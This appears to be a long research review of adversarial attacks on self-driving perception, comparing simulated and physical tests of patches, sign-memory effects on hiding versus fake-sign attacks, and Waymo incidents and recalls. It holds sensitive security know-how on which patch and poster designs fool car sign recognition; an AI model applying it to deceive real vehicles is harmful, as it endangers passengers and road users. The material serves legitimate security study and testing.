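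Two other studies measured the effect on the machine's behaviour. In the physical test from *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker displayed a sequence of patches on a phone screen to steer a vehicle left, right or straight ahead. Without an attack, the average steering angle was 1.4 degrees in one environment and 0.3 degrees in the other. Under attack, it changed consistently with the displayed patch. The researchers varied brightness, contrast, size and blur while computing the patches, and they credit this variation for the attack's success.

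*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) studies robots whose models turn pictures and written instructions into movements. The robot failed its task in all three physical trials, which put the patch in different places. But the paper reports that attacks were harder to transfer to physical robots than between simulated settings. It suggests that real scenes contain more clutter, noise, blur and distortion, and that smoothing a physical robot's movements can partly reduce the effect of a bad decision. If so, a simulated attack can overstate the danger even when the patch looks correct, because the simulated robot carries out its model's errors more exactly than a physical robot would.

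The stop-sign comparison by Shen and colleagues is a better guide to the size of the gap between simulation and real vehicles because it measured the same thing in both. It needed only one patch and 20 drives, so cost alone doesn't explain the lack of comparable figures for newer attacks.

### Printed patches in reconstructed scenes

Yuan and Zhang provide such figures for patches in reconstructed scenes. Their method, AdvScene, works in four steps:

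1. Photograph a real scene from many positions.
2. Represent the scene as a large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids, and adjust them until pictures rendered from the model match the photographs. (This technique is called 3D Gaussian splatting.)
3. Compute a patch for one view and attach it to an object in the model.
4. Render the object from other distances and angles, and record where the attack still works.

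They checked the method on seven scenes, which contained three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed each patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions. They then rendered the model from the same positions and gave both sets of pictures to the same image classifier. They also tried a simpler method, warping the flat patch to fit each view and pasting it in. The table shows the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as the attacker wanted.

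| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
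| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All pictures | All angles | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The overall rates for printed and reconstructed patches differ by only 0.7 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang subtract this difference from 100% and report the result as 99.3% consistency. The share of pictures on which the two tests agreed could be much lower, because missed attacks and false alarms cancel out in an average.

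Some of the errors in the table cancel out, because the reconstructed scenes slightly understated the attack's success in three of the eight groups and overstated it in the other five. Up to 3 metres, the error was at most about 5 percentage points. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overstated success by 15 to 17 points, perhaps because small errors in the model matter more when the object fills fewer pixels.

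The pasted patch was a very poor match for the printed one at close range and steep angles, where it still worked in 60% of pictures while the printed patch had almost no effect. At long range, it was closer to the printed result than the reconstruction was, but it understated the attack, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

The long-range rows matter most for driving because the stop-sign attacker's patch has to start working 42 metres away. A stop sign is larger than a book, so the distances aren't directly comparable, but the method was least accurate when the object looked small. Yuan and Zhang therefore treat their near- and medium-distance results as the reliable ones.

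They then mapped the attack in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes from a public Waymo dataset, rendering 2,457 views of each. In the driving scenes, they measured how often a patch hid a traffic sign from two detectors. The patch worked over a limited range of positions, which differed between the detectors. The range was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. These maps are predictions, since the team printed no patches for the Waymo scenes and had checked its method only with a classifier.

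The same rendered tests suggest which design steps help an attacker. Patches computed with varied angles, sizes and perspectives worked over a much wider range than patches computed for a single view. Adding only blur and noise made almost no difference. A penalty for colours that printers reproduce badly also made almost no difference, but it is meant to help a patch survive printing. The rendered tests did not include printing, so this result may not hold for printed patches.

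### Simulators built from recordings

The strongest recent reply to critics of simulation relies partly on reconstruction, which means building the simulator from recordings of real streets. Much of the disagreement between paired simulated and real tests comes from artificial-looking pictures, so reconstruction might remove much of it. In the mixed-reality tests, real pictures were enough to restore the correct outcome on the harder course, which supports this reasoning.

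Developers can use recordings to reconstruct a street in three dimensions, as AdvScene does, and render it from positions that the recording car never occupied. They can also use recordings to train a network that translates a simulator's pictures into realistic ones, or to train a world model, a network that learns from video to predict what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the world model generates a picture, the driving system responds with a steering or braking command, and the world model uses that command to generate the next picture. Stocco and colleagues mention an early example, Waymo's SurfelGAN, which generates realistic sensor data without a hand-built virtual world.

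Some evidence suggests that pictures generated by a neural network preserve the information a car needs for ordinary driving. Stocco and colleagues translated simulated pictures of their track into realistic ones, then used them to train a second network to estimate the car's position. On photographs from the real track, its estimates were off by an average of 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width. The translated pictures must therefore have shown the lane in nearly the right place.

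Lambertenghi and colleagues call such methods promising but warn that they can introduce artefacts and invented content, take more computing time and do not correct errors in how the simulated car moves. In their 2026 mapping study, they add that realistic content does not by itself show that simulated and physical test verdicts agree.

An adversarial patch is a harder test of a simulator than a lane is, because the patch's effect may depend on details that barely affect overall picture quality. For example, a patched sign measuring 50 by 50 pixels covers about 0.12% of a 1,920 by 1,080 picture. If the simulator gets every value on the sign wrong by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error over the whole picture rises by only about 0.00012. A developer could therefore report excellent picture quality even if the simulator blurred the patch too much for the test to be useful.

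The simulator has to keep more detail as the vehicle gets closer to the sign. If a 75-centimetre sign is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, each pixel covers 3 centimetres of the sign, and the real camera can't record much finer detail. At 10 metres, each pixel covers about 0.75 centimetres. A reconstruction that loses details smaller than 3 centimetres might therefore be adequate at the start of the approach but misleading near the braking point.

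AdvScene gives partial evidence on whether a fine pattern survives reconstruction. Yuan and Zhang warn that the ellipsoids fitted to a clean object may not be able to reproduce a patch's fine detail, so they added many new ellipsoids in the area of the patch and took the colours directly from the digital design. The close match up to 3 metres shows that a pattern inserted this way can keep its effect. But it doesn't show whether reconstruction can recover a pattern from photographs, which would be necessary if the recording car had driven past a sign that already carried a patch.

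World models may have more difficulty reproducing an adversarial patch. Because they are trained to generate likely pictures, they might replace the patch's unlikely pattern with an ordinary sign surface or change it from frame to frame. The detector could then pass the test but still be fooled by the patch on a real road. Artefacts in the generated pictures could also confuse the detector even without the patch, which would cause false alarms.

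Developers could check both possibilities with a fairly simple paired test. They would drive towards a sign carrying a printed patch, recreate the approach in the learned simulator and run the same detector on the real and simulated frames. Repeating the comparison with an unaltered sign would separate the patch's effect from the simulator's artefacts. The comparison should cover every frame of the approach, especially those around the braking point.

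## Tests on cars already on sale

Outside researchers can buy or rent a production car and drive it past an altered sign without waiting for the manufacturer to publish paired tests. They can't look inside the software, so they judge the attack by what the car displays or how it drives. But the test includes the camera, detector and undisclosed checks in the cars customers drive, which outsiders can only guess at when they build a simulator.

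### Early tests by security firms

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described how stickers on the road led a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system into the lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers had reverse-engineered the software to study it, but they noted that the sticker attack itself did not require breaking into the target car's computer.

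Before creating the false lane with three stickers, the team had tried to hide a real lane marking by blurring it. According to IFLScience, the car easily recognised the blurred marking, and the team concluded that it would be difficult to hide a lane from a moving Tesla with unobtrusive changes.

Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. That answer depends on an attentive driver and wouldn't apply to a robotaxi. The team had also used an adversarial image to switch on the windscreen wipers, but it showed the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, so Tesla's objection to this test is stronger.

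McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported tests with altered speed-limit signs. The researchers first tested their own sign classifier, connected to a webcam. It still read a 35 mph sign correctly when they covered part of the sign or put stickers in random places, but four stickers in particular positions made it misread the sign. They then tested altered signs on two 2016 Teslas, whose Mobileye cameras read 35 as 85. The misreading persisted as the researchers removed stickers, and eventually a two-inch strip of black tape on the 3 was enough to cause it.

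In this case the error made the cruise control accelerate towards 85 mph until the driver braked. This seemed to happen only when the driver had just switched the cruise control on by double-tapping the lever. McAfee considered the work highly academic at the time.

The production camera was easier to fool than the laboratory webcam classifier. A developer who had tested only the webcam classifier would have concluded that an attack required four carefully placed stickers. Gilmer and colleagues expected attackers to use crude methods, and the result also supports that view, although McAfee found the tape attack by simplifying a computed pattern.

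Tesla and Mobileye both thanked McAfee but announced no plans to change the existing cameras. Mobileye's newer camera did not misread the sign in what McAfee called very limited testing. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) quotes a statement from Mobileye, which said that a sign altered this way can also fool human drivers and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver. Mobileye added that autonomous cars would also rely on other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. Tesla did not answer Beene's request for comment.

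### Three published attacks on four cars

Both firms tested Teslas, so their results gave little idea of how other cars would respond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried three published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. The attacks were Robust Physical Perturbations, Seeing Isn't Believing and Fooling the Eyes, the same three that the group had tried in its 2023 simulator study of stop signs.

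The team chose these attacks because they were the only hiding attacks that other researchers had shown to transfer to unknown models in the physical world, so they had the best chance of working on a closed system. It computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The team tested 30 of the 48 possible combinations of patch and car, presumably because not every car displays both signs.

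In each run, a car approached the patched sign at 5 miles per hour in bright afternoon sunlight. The attack failed if the car's display showed the correct sign. The team made three runs for each combination.

Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in every run, and the other 28 never hid it. The overall attack success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful combinations involved the stop-sign function of the same car.

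Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any single combination, since three failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. But the results for all 30 combinations together are strong evidence that the published average doesn't apply to these cars. If every patch had worked in 51.6% of runs, about three combinations would be expected to fail all three times, and 28 did.

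The average also hides the results for the car with the weak stop-sign function. On that car, two of the published attacks appear to work more reliably than they did on research models, even though the attackers had never seen its software. Wang, Xie and colleagues stress that some production systems can be much more vulnerable than academic ones, but that success on one car does little to predict success on another. Fooling the Eyes had reported a successful attack on a commercial system, but the attack did not work on most of the cars in the larger test.

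The team informed the companies and kept the car models anonymous. It published a list of five cars but had tested only four of them, so that readers can't identify the vulnerable one. This protects the manufacturer and its customers, but it also prevents others from repeating the test on the same car or checking whether an update has fixed the fault. The paper quotes no replies from the companies.

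### Cars that remember signs

To find out why most of the attacks failed, the team tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. It showed each car model a stop sign for one second, hid the sign and waited 60 seconds. Three of the four still displayed it.

The trackers discussed earlier would have dropped the sign within about two seconds. Wang, Xie and colleagues call the design spatial memorisation because it depends on place instead of time. The car stores the sign's type and position until it no longer has to react to the sign, for example after driving past it.

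Once a car with sign memory has stored a stop sign, later missed detections won't delete it, however many there are. An attacker therefore can't wait for the tracker to drop the sign, and the patch has to work from the greatest distance at which the car could recognise the sign.

Sign memory doesn't explain all the results. The fourth model did not keep the sign for 60 seconds, yet the attacks failed on it too. The model on which two attacks succeeded does have sign memory, so those patches must have prevented the car from storing the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore describe the memory as one likely major factor. The attacks may also have failed because the patches didn't transfer to the detectors in the other cars.

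### Why false signs are easier than hidden ones

The memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To calculate these effects, Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the car's approach to the sign into segments of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is how long it needs to see a sign before storing it. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one segment, but a hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, because detecting the sign in one segment is enough for the car to store it.

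Let h₁ to hₙ be the probabilities that a hiding attack works in each of n segments, and a₁ to aₙ the same for an appearing attack. If the segments are independent, the probabilities for the whole approach are:

hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

appearing = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

In the team's simplest example, an attack never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second, so its average success rate is 50%. A hiding attack with these rates always fails because the car stores the sign in the first segment, while an appearing attack always succeeds.

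The table applies the formulas to ten independent segments with the same success rate in each.

| Success rate in each segment | Hiding attack over the whole approach | Appearing attack over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically 0% | 10% |
| 10% | Practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Practically 100% |

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment of an approach succeeds in 35% of approaches. To hide the sign in 90% of approaches, the attacker needs a 99% success rate in every segment. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time in each segment succeeds in 65% of approaches.

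Outcomes in real segments are correlated, because a patch that works at 20 metres in a given light will probably also work at 18. In the extreme case, where the light determines the outcome in all ten segments, a hiding attack that works in 90% of segments succeeds in 90% of approaches, and an appearing attack that works in 10% of segments succeeds in 10%. Real results should lie between this extreme and full independence, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

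When the team recalculated the success rates of the three published hiding attacks with its new measure, two fell to 6.6% or less. The third, for Seeing Isn't Believing, fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. The recalculated rate for transfer attacks was about 13%.

The new measure can also change which research looks worthwhile. Some refinements raised an attack's frame-by-frame success by more than 20 percentage points but its success over the whole approach by only about one point. In one earlier paper with both kinds of attack, the hiding attack looked easier than the appearing attack by the old measure but was much harder by the new one.

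In the security lab's 2019 lane experiment, too, hiding a lane from the Tesla was difficult, while getting it to detect a fake one was easy. Nobody has shown that the Tesla remembered lanes the way these cars remember signs, so the similarity may have another cause.

Sign memory protects the car when a lorry briefly blocks the view of a stop sign, and it defeats most hiding attacks for the same reason. But it also keeps a brief false detection as a phantom sign until the car has passed the spot. A tracker that discards signs after six frames would drop the phantom almost at once.

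### The effect of driving slowly

The team drove at 5 miles per hour, which the formulas suggest made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. Suppose that a car can recognise a sign from 40 metres and needs half a second to store it. At 5 miles per hour, it covers 1.1 metres in that time, so the approach contains 36 segments. At 30 miles per hour, there are only six. A patch with a 90% success rate in each segment would hide the sign in 2% of slow approaches and 53% of fast ones.

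The true difference is probably smaller, because views taken a metre apart are nearly identical, so the slow segments are far from independent. Still, a patch that failed in all three slow runs might do better at normal speed. In Shen and colleagues' simulator, driving slowly helped the attacker because the tracker dropped signs after a fixed time. But when a system keeps detected signs in memory, driving slowly gives the detector more chances to detect the sign.

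The tests share two further limits. Strong sunlight is only one of the conditions people drive in, and whether a sign appears on the display doesn't establish what the car would have done. Some cars display a sign only to inform the driver, so hiding it removes a reminder without changing how the car brakes. A car could also use a detection internally without displaying it. The results therefore fall between the component level and the system level, because they cover the camera, the detector and the memory but not the brakes.

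### What a simulator would have predicted

Before the test, an outsider estimating the risk to these cars would probably have used an open-source detector in a simulator. If the simulation had applied the published success rates to each frame, with no tracker or sign memory, it would have predicted that the attacks work about half the time. Compared with the runs on real cars, that prediction would have been too high for 28 of the 30 attacks and too low for the other two.

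Adding a tracker would have helped in most cases. In the main test of the group's 2023 simulations, the original versions of the same three attacks never made the car run the stop sign. A developer who relied on that result would have been wrong about the two most important combinations, although it was correct for the other 28.

The sign memory is easy to simulate because, unlike ink or lens glare, it is a software rule. A programmer who knows about it can add it in a few lines. The new success measure in effect simulates it by applying the rule to detection rates measured on research models. The result for transfer attacks is about 13%, much closer than the original 51.6% to the 6.67% measured on the cars. A single experiment on production cars led to this improvement, but the calculation can be done without a car.

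The rule doesn't help predict which patch fools which detector, which is the other half of the problem. Only tests on the vulnerable car's own detector could have shown that two of the patches would work on it. The manufacturer already has that detector and the real memory rule, and can run both in a simulator. The results are therefore evidence mainly against simulations that use open-source software in place of a closed product. It isn't publicly known whether the manufacturer's own simulator would have exposed the weak stop-sign function, because no company has published such a comparison for these cars.

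### Posters that cars take for signs

If appearing attacks are easier on cars with sign memory, they deserve more attention than the hiding attacks that many earlier tests focused on. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack on production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Two of them also belong to the group that tested the four cars. They used an image generator to produce posters that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as a particular traffic sign. An attacker could put such a poster on a billboard or on the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

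The researchers tested two cars from leading brands in real driving on a sunny afternoon. One doesn't recognise stop signs, so they used a poster imitating a 5 km/h speed limit sign for that car and one imitating a "Children Crossing" sign for the other. They placed the posters in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. After every run they moved the car away to clear its memory, as Wang, Xie and colleagues recommend.

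The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of the runs, compared with a success rate of 6.67% for hiding attacks. The memory formulas predict a difference in this direction, but the two experiments used different cars and different kinds of pattern, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of memory. Counting a run as a success if the false sign shows up at any point also favours appearing attacks.

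A false limit of 5 km/h would be dangerous on a motorway if the car braked for it and surprised the traffic behind. The display doesn't show whether the car would have braked. In the McAfee test, the misread sign affected the car's speed in only one cruise-control mode.

Ma and colleagues instead studied the car's reaction in simulation, using the PASS platform with CARLA. They placed a poster that imitates a stop sign by the road and repeated the drive ten times from random starting positions. The simulated car stopped for the new poster every time but never for any of three older patterns. The team attributes the difference to the distance at which the patterns are detected. In outdoor recordings, a detector mistook the new poster for a stop sign from as far away as 30 metres, but recognised one of the older patterns only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react.

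Sign memory lets a car retain a sign that it detected only briefly. This would probably not have made that older pattern effective, because the detection came late in the approach. Other patterns that are detected intermittently at long range might work much better on a car with sign memory than in a simulator without it.

The simulated stops and the road results can't be compared directly, because the simulator used stop-sign posters while the production cars were tested with imitations of other signs. A direct comparison would need a production car that brakes for stop signs by itself, the same printed poster in both settings and a record of the car's speed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two commercial systems and two types of sign may not represent the market, and that they don't yet understand why their patterns transfer so well. They withheld the brand names for responsible disclosure,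 and the paper includes no response from the manufacturers.

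## Records from public roads

Researchers choose the time and place of their tests on production cars, but driverless taxis meet the public every day, including people who want to stop them. The taxis' failures lead to news reports, recalls and federal investigations. Investigators and reporters did not attribute any of the cases below to a computed pattern such as an adversarial patch. But these are only cases that made the news or led to official action, so they can't establish that no such attack has caused harm. Most involve Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest robotaxi service in the United States.

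### Traffic cones and other crude interference

In the summer of 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco activist group, began disabling driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. According to Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, this worked on both companies' cars. Mission Local (2023) described one evening in July when four members carried cones in their bicycle baskets and targeted three cars. An organiser told NPR that the group thought the cones made a funny image that could captivate people.

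Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reported dozens of incidents, at a time when the two companies had a few hundred cars in the city. Urban@UW wrote that a car stayed frozen until somebody removed the cone, but KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reported that a technician had to reset it. Neither company answered when KQED asked why cones disable the cars, and it is unclear whether either changed its software in response to the incidents.

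Nobody computed a pattern for the cones, but an adversarial example can also be an object that someone puts in place. Whether the cones count as one depends on why the cars stopped. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, mentions two explanations. One is that the cars treat cones as marking a no-go zone. In that case the trick closely resembles an appearing attack, because a real cone makes the cars respond to a road closure that doesn't exist. The other is that the cone blocks the cameras. Stopping is then a reasonable response to a blocked view, and the trick is more like putting film over a lens.

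Under either explanation, the activists needed no surrogate model or gradient to find a weakness that two closed systems shared. This supports the sceptics who expect attackers to prefer crude methods. It also shows a limit of testing that is separate from the reality gap. A simulator could reveal the problem without accurate colours or daylight, but only if somebody thought of putting a cone on the bonnet.

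Cones appeared again in Denver in autumn 2026, after Waymo began offering rides there in September. Tangermann describes a man who pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of Waymo cars, traps them with cones and throws eggs at them. According to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, police linked him to at least 30 incidents. The district attorney's office didn't press charges because it saw no damage, although Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000.

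Only part of this is an attack on perception. The Corolla is a real obstacle, and a human driver would stop for it too. The cones rely on the car's caution, since a human driver could get out and move them. In Denver the cones stood around the car, so those incidents don't show whether a cone on the bonnet still stops it.

People can also stop a Waymo by standing close to it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that in January a man punched a car's windows for six minutes while three passengers were inside. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and did not drive it away remotely. The car left by itself once the man had stepped far enough away. It had correctly detected a person, so this wasn't an adversarial example, but the incident shows that immobilising a car can be enough to endanger its passengers.

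Developers can't solve these problems by making the cars less cautious around people and cones. A car that paid less attention to cones would be harder to trap but more dangerous at roadworks, where Waymo's cars have already shown too little caution.

### Three faults and their recalls

Waymo has recalled its software several times after failures on public roads. It owns the cars, so a recall can consist of a software update and a report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

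In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six occurred in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The other seven occurred in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company updated the software in June to correct these errors and reduce speed when a car may be in such a zone.

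The problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A further recall covered 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (TecnoAndroid, *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. Its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, which works for a hazard confined to one type of road but not for an adversarial patch that could appear on any street.

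The school-bus recall corrected a fault introduced by a software update. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software wrongly classified some cars waiting for a school bus with its stop arm out as being in the way, and they drove on. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its cars on the road. It sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation", and knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

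Cars continued to pass school buses after that. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and asked a remote worker whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. A human check therefore failed in a situation where the car itself had been right to stop. (Five other vehicles also passed the bus.)

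In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it was complete. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

The third fault involved barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar objects between December 2022 and December 2024. No one was injured. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the car detected the barrier or how it responded, without saying which applied in each case. Waymo had already identified the problem when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, and it updated the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December. The last collision happened on 11 December, but Waymo doesn't say whether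 that car had the update.

The three reports don't mention simulation, so they don't show that simulation missed the failures behind these recalls. Waymo may have simulated the scenarios and seen no failure, or it may never have simulated them. Waymo also doesn't explain how it validated the school-bus correction. The school-bus and construction-zone cases do show that similar failures can recur on the road after a developer has found a cause and released a fix.

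These records also show that better graphics can't correct some faults. If the software recognises a school bus but misjudges whether its own vehicle is blocking the bus, realistic camera images won't correct the mistake. A simulator would have to present the right traffic situation and reproduce how the other vehicles behave.

An attacker may be able to trigger an ordinary fault on purpose. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo followed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. The obstruction happened by chance, but someone could have caused it deliberately without knowing anything about the model. Waymo has since updated the software.

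### Crash rates

The recalls should be weighed against a very large number of uneventful miles. According to Stumpf, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by December 2026 and were adding 4 million a week. At that pace, the fleet covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months, but driving that far shows that the cars match the human death rate only if nobody dies.

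Waymo's own figures are very favourable. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported a similar result from 170 million miles, and Waymo described its cars as 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. By November 2026, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

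All these figures come from Waymo and describe its own cars. They also depend on which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison, because the risk per mile varies with road type, city and time of day. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* supported Waymo's claim. (NPR receives money from Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.) The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

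Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. According to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated.

If the 95% figure is right, it is a strong argument that rare attacks matter little to average safety. For every 100 serious crashes among comparable human drivers, Waymo's cars would have five. Attacks would have to cause another 95, or 19 times as many as everything else combined, before the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. A passenger or a regulator could reasonably prefer such a fleet even if somebody knew how to fool it. But this argument is only about total harm, and a developer still needs to know whether one pattern could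 fool thousands of cars that run the same software.

### Why the road record leaves the question open

Suppose investigators examined all 270 million miles and found no harm from a designed attack. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1 harmful attacks per 100 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, that rate would mean a little over two harmful attacks a year. If investigators recognised only one attack in ten, the upper limit would rise to about 23 a year.

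An attack may be difficult to recognise. If a patch made a car miss a chain across a road, the collision would resemble the ordinary ones, which Waymo attributed to how the car detected the object. The recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, but it contains no explanation in any of the three reports. The form has no field for whether someone manipulated what the car perceived. A laser leaves nothing at the scene, and people may mistake a patch for graffiti. Investigators would probably have to check the sensor recordings specifically for signs of an attack.

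Crash summaries often focus on what a witness could see. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026), for example, describes a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school. The child suffered minor injuries. That crash has an obvious ordinary explanation, but an attack in equally confusing traffic could appear to have one too.

Crude interference is much easier to document, partly because the people responsible often want publicity. Safe Street Rebel, for example, posted videos and spoke to reporters. Someone trying to cause a crash would have good reason to hide, so the public record probably overstates the share of interference that is harmless and conspicuous.

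Even a complete record would not predict future attacks well, because their number depends on what people decide to do. One man apparently accounts for at least 30 incidents in Denver within three months of Waymo's launch. If someone published a printable pattern that worked on a whole fleet, the rate could rise just as suddenly. There may have been few attacks so far because the cars are hard to fool, or only because few people have tried.

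The low crash rates also don't measure how much simulation contributes to safety. Waymo has built simulators, including SurfelGAN, but its record also reflects its sensors, road tests, remote workers, restrictions on where the cars drive, and corrections made after failures on public roads, as in the school-bus case. Isolating the effect of simulation would require comparing versions of the software that differ only in how much simulated testing they received, which can't be done with one fleet's crash totals.

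## What test engineers and regulators accept as evidence

Before a driving system reaches public roads, its developers must decide whether they have tested it enough, and in many countries a regulator has to agree. Developers and regulators both rely partly on simulation. Researchers have published a lot on making simulators more realistic but have less often checked whether the extra realism changes which tests a car passes.

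### Research on reducing the reality gap

In their 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of driving systems. They selected these from 4,195 publications since 2018 that they found in a bibliographic database. Of the 235 studies, 76% try to reduce the gap and 94% report some validation or measurement, but only 61, about a quarter, use more than one family of measures. The families cover how well the sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe.

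If a team improves a simulator's shadows and its images look more like photographs, that is evidence only that the images are more realistic. To show that the simulated tests have become more reliable, the team would have to run the same tests on a real car and find that the simulated and real verdicts agree more often than before. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that neither a more realistic component nor the use of several families of measures establishes such agreement alone. A study can report better images and more accurate braking without checking whether either affects which tests the car passes.

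Test engineers and regulators also distinguish between real data that developers use to build a simulator and real data they use to check it. A street reconstructed from recordings contains a lot of real information, but comparing it only with other recordings doesn't show developers whether a car would behave the same way in the simulation as on the real street.

The research is also unevenly spread across the topics that matter for adversarial patches. Camera perception is the most common single target, with 56 studies. Yet among the studies that try to reduce the gap, 41 generate or alter scenes and sensor data, while only six model the physics of the camera alone and two more model it together with lidar and radar. The classification has no category for attacks, although the corpus includes the model-car experiment by Stocco and colleagues, which tested some attacks.

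The search covered only peer-reviewed work in English, so the counts describe what researchers publish and say little about what companies do.

### What engineers trust simulation for

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Five of the companies make motor vehicles. The participants included testers, engineers and managers, with two to twelve years of experience in automated driving. Seven were existing contacts of the research team, so the sample may not be typical.

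Nearly all of them described combining simulation with tests on hardware and vehicles. How far they trust simulation depends on the purpose. A simulator good enough for testing planning and control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

Planning is easier to test in simulation than perception, because a planner works from a list of objects with positions and speeds, which a simulator can supply exactly. Perception depends on lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour, which participants described as costly or difficult to reproduce. One chief engineer added that simple object models often suffice for traditional rule-based systems, while learned systems depend on large amounts of sensor data. As developers replace rules with learned components, more of the testing therefore depends on sensor data, which simulators reproduce less accurately than object lists.

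A participant from a British technology company raised a problem that better graphics can't solve. A neural network may behave differently after engineers convert it for the car's computer, which has less capacity than the development machines. They may have to round the network's parameters or remove some of them, and then repeat the simulated tests. They also need to repeat attack tests, because a patch that fails against the development version may work against the compressed one.

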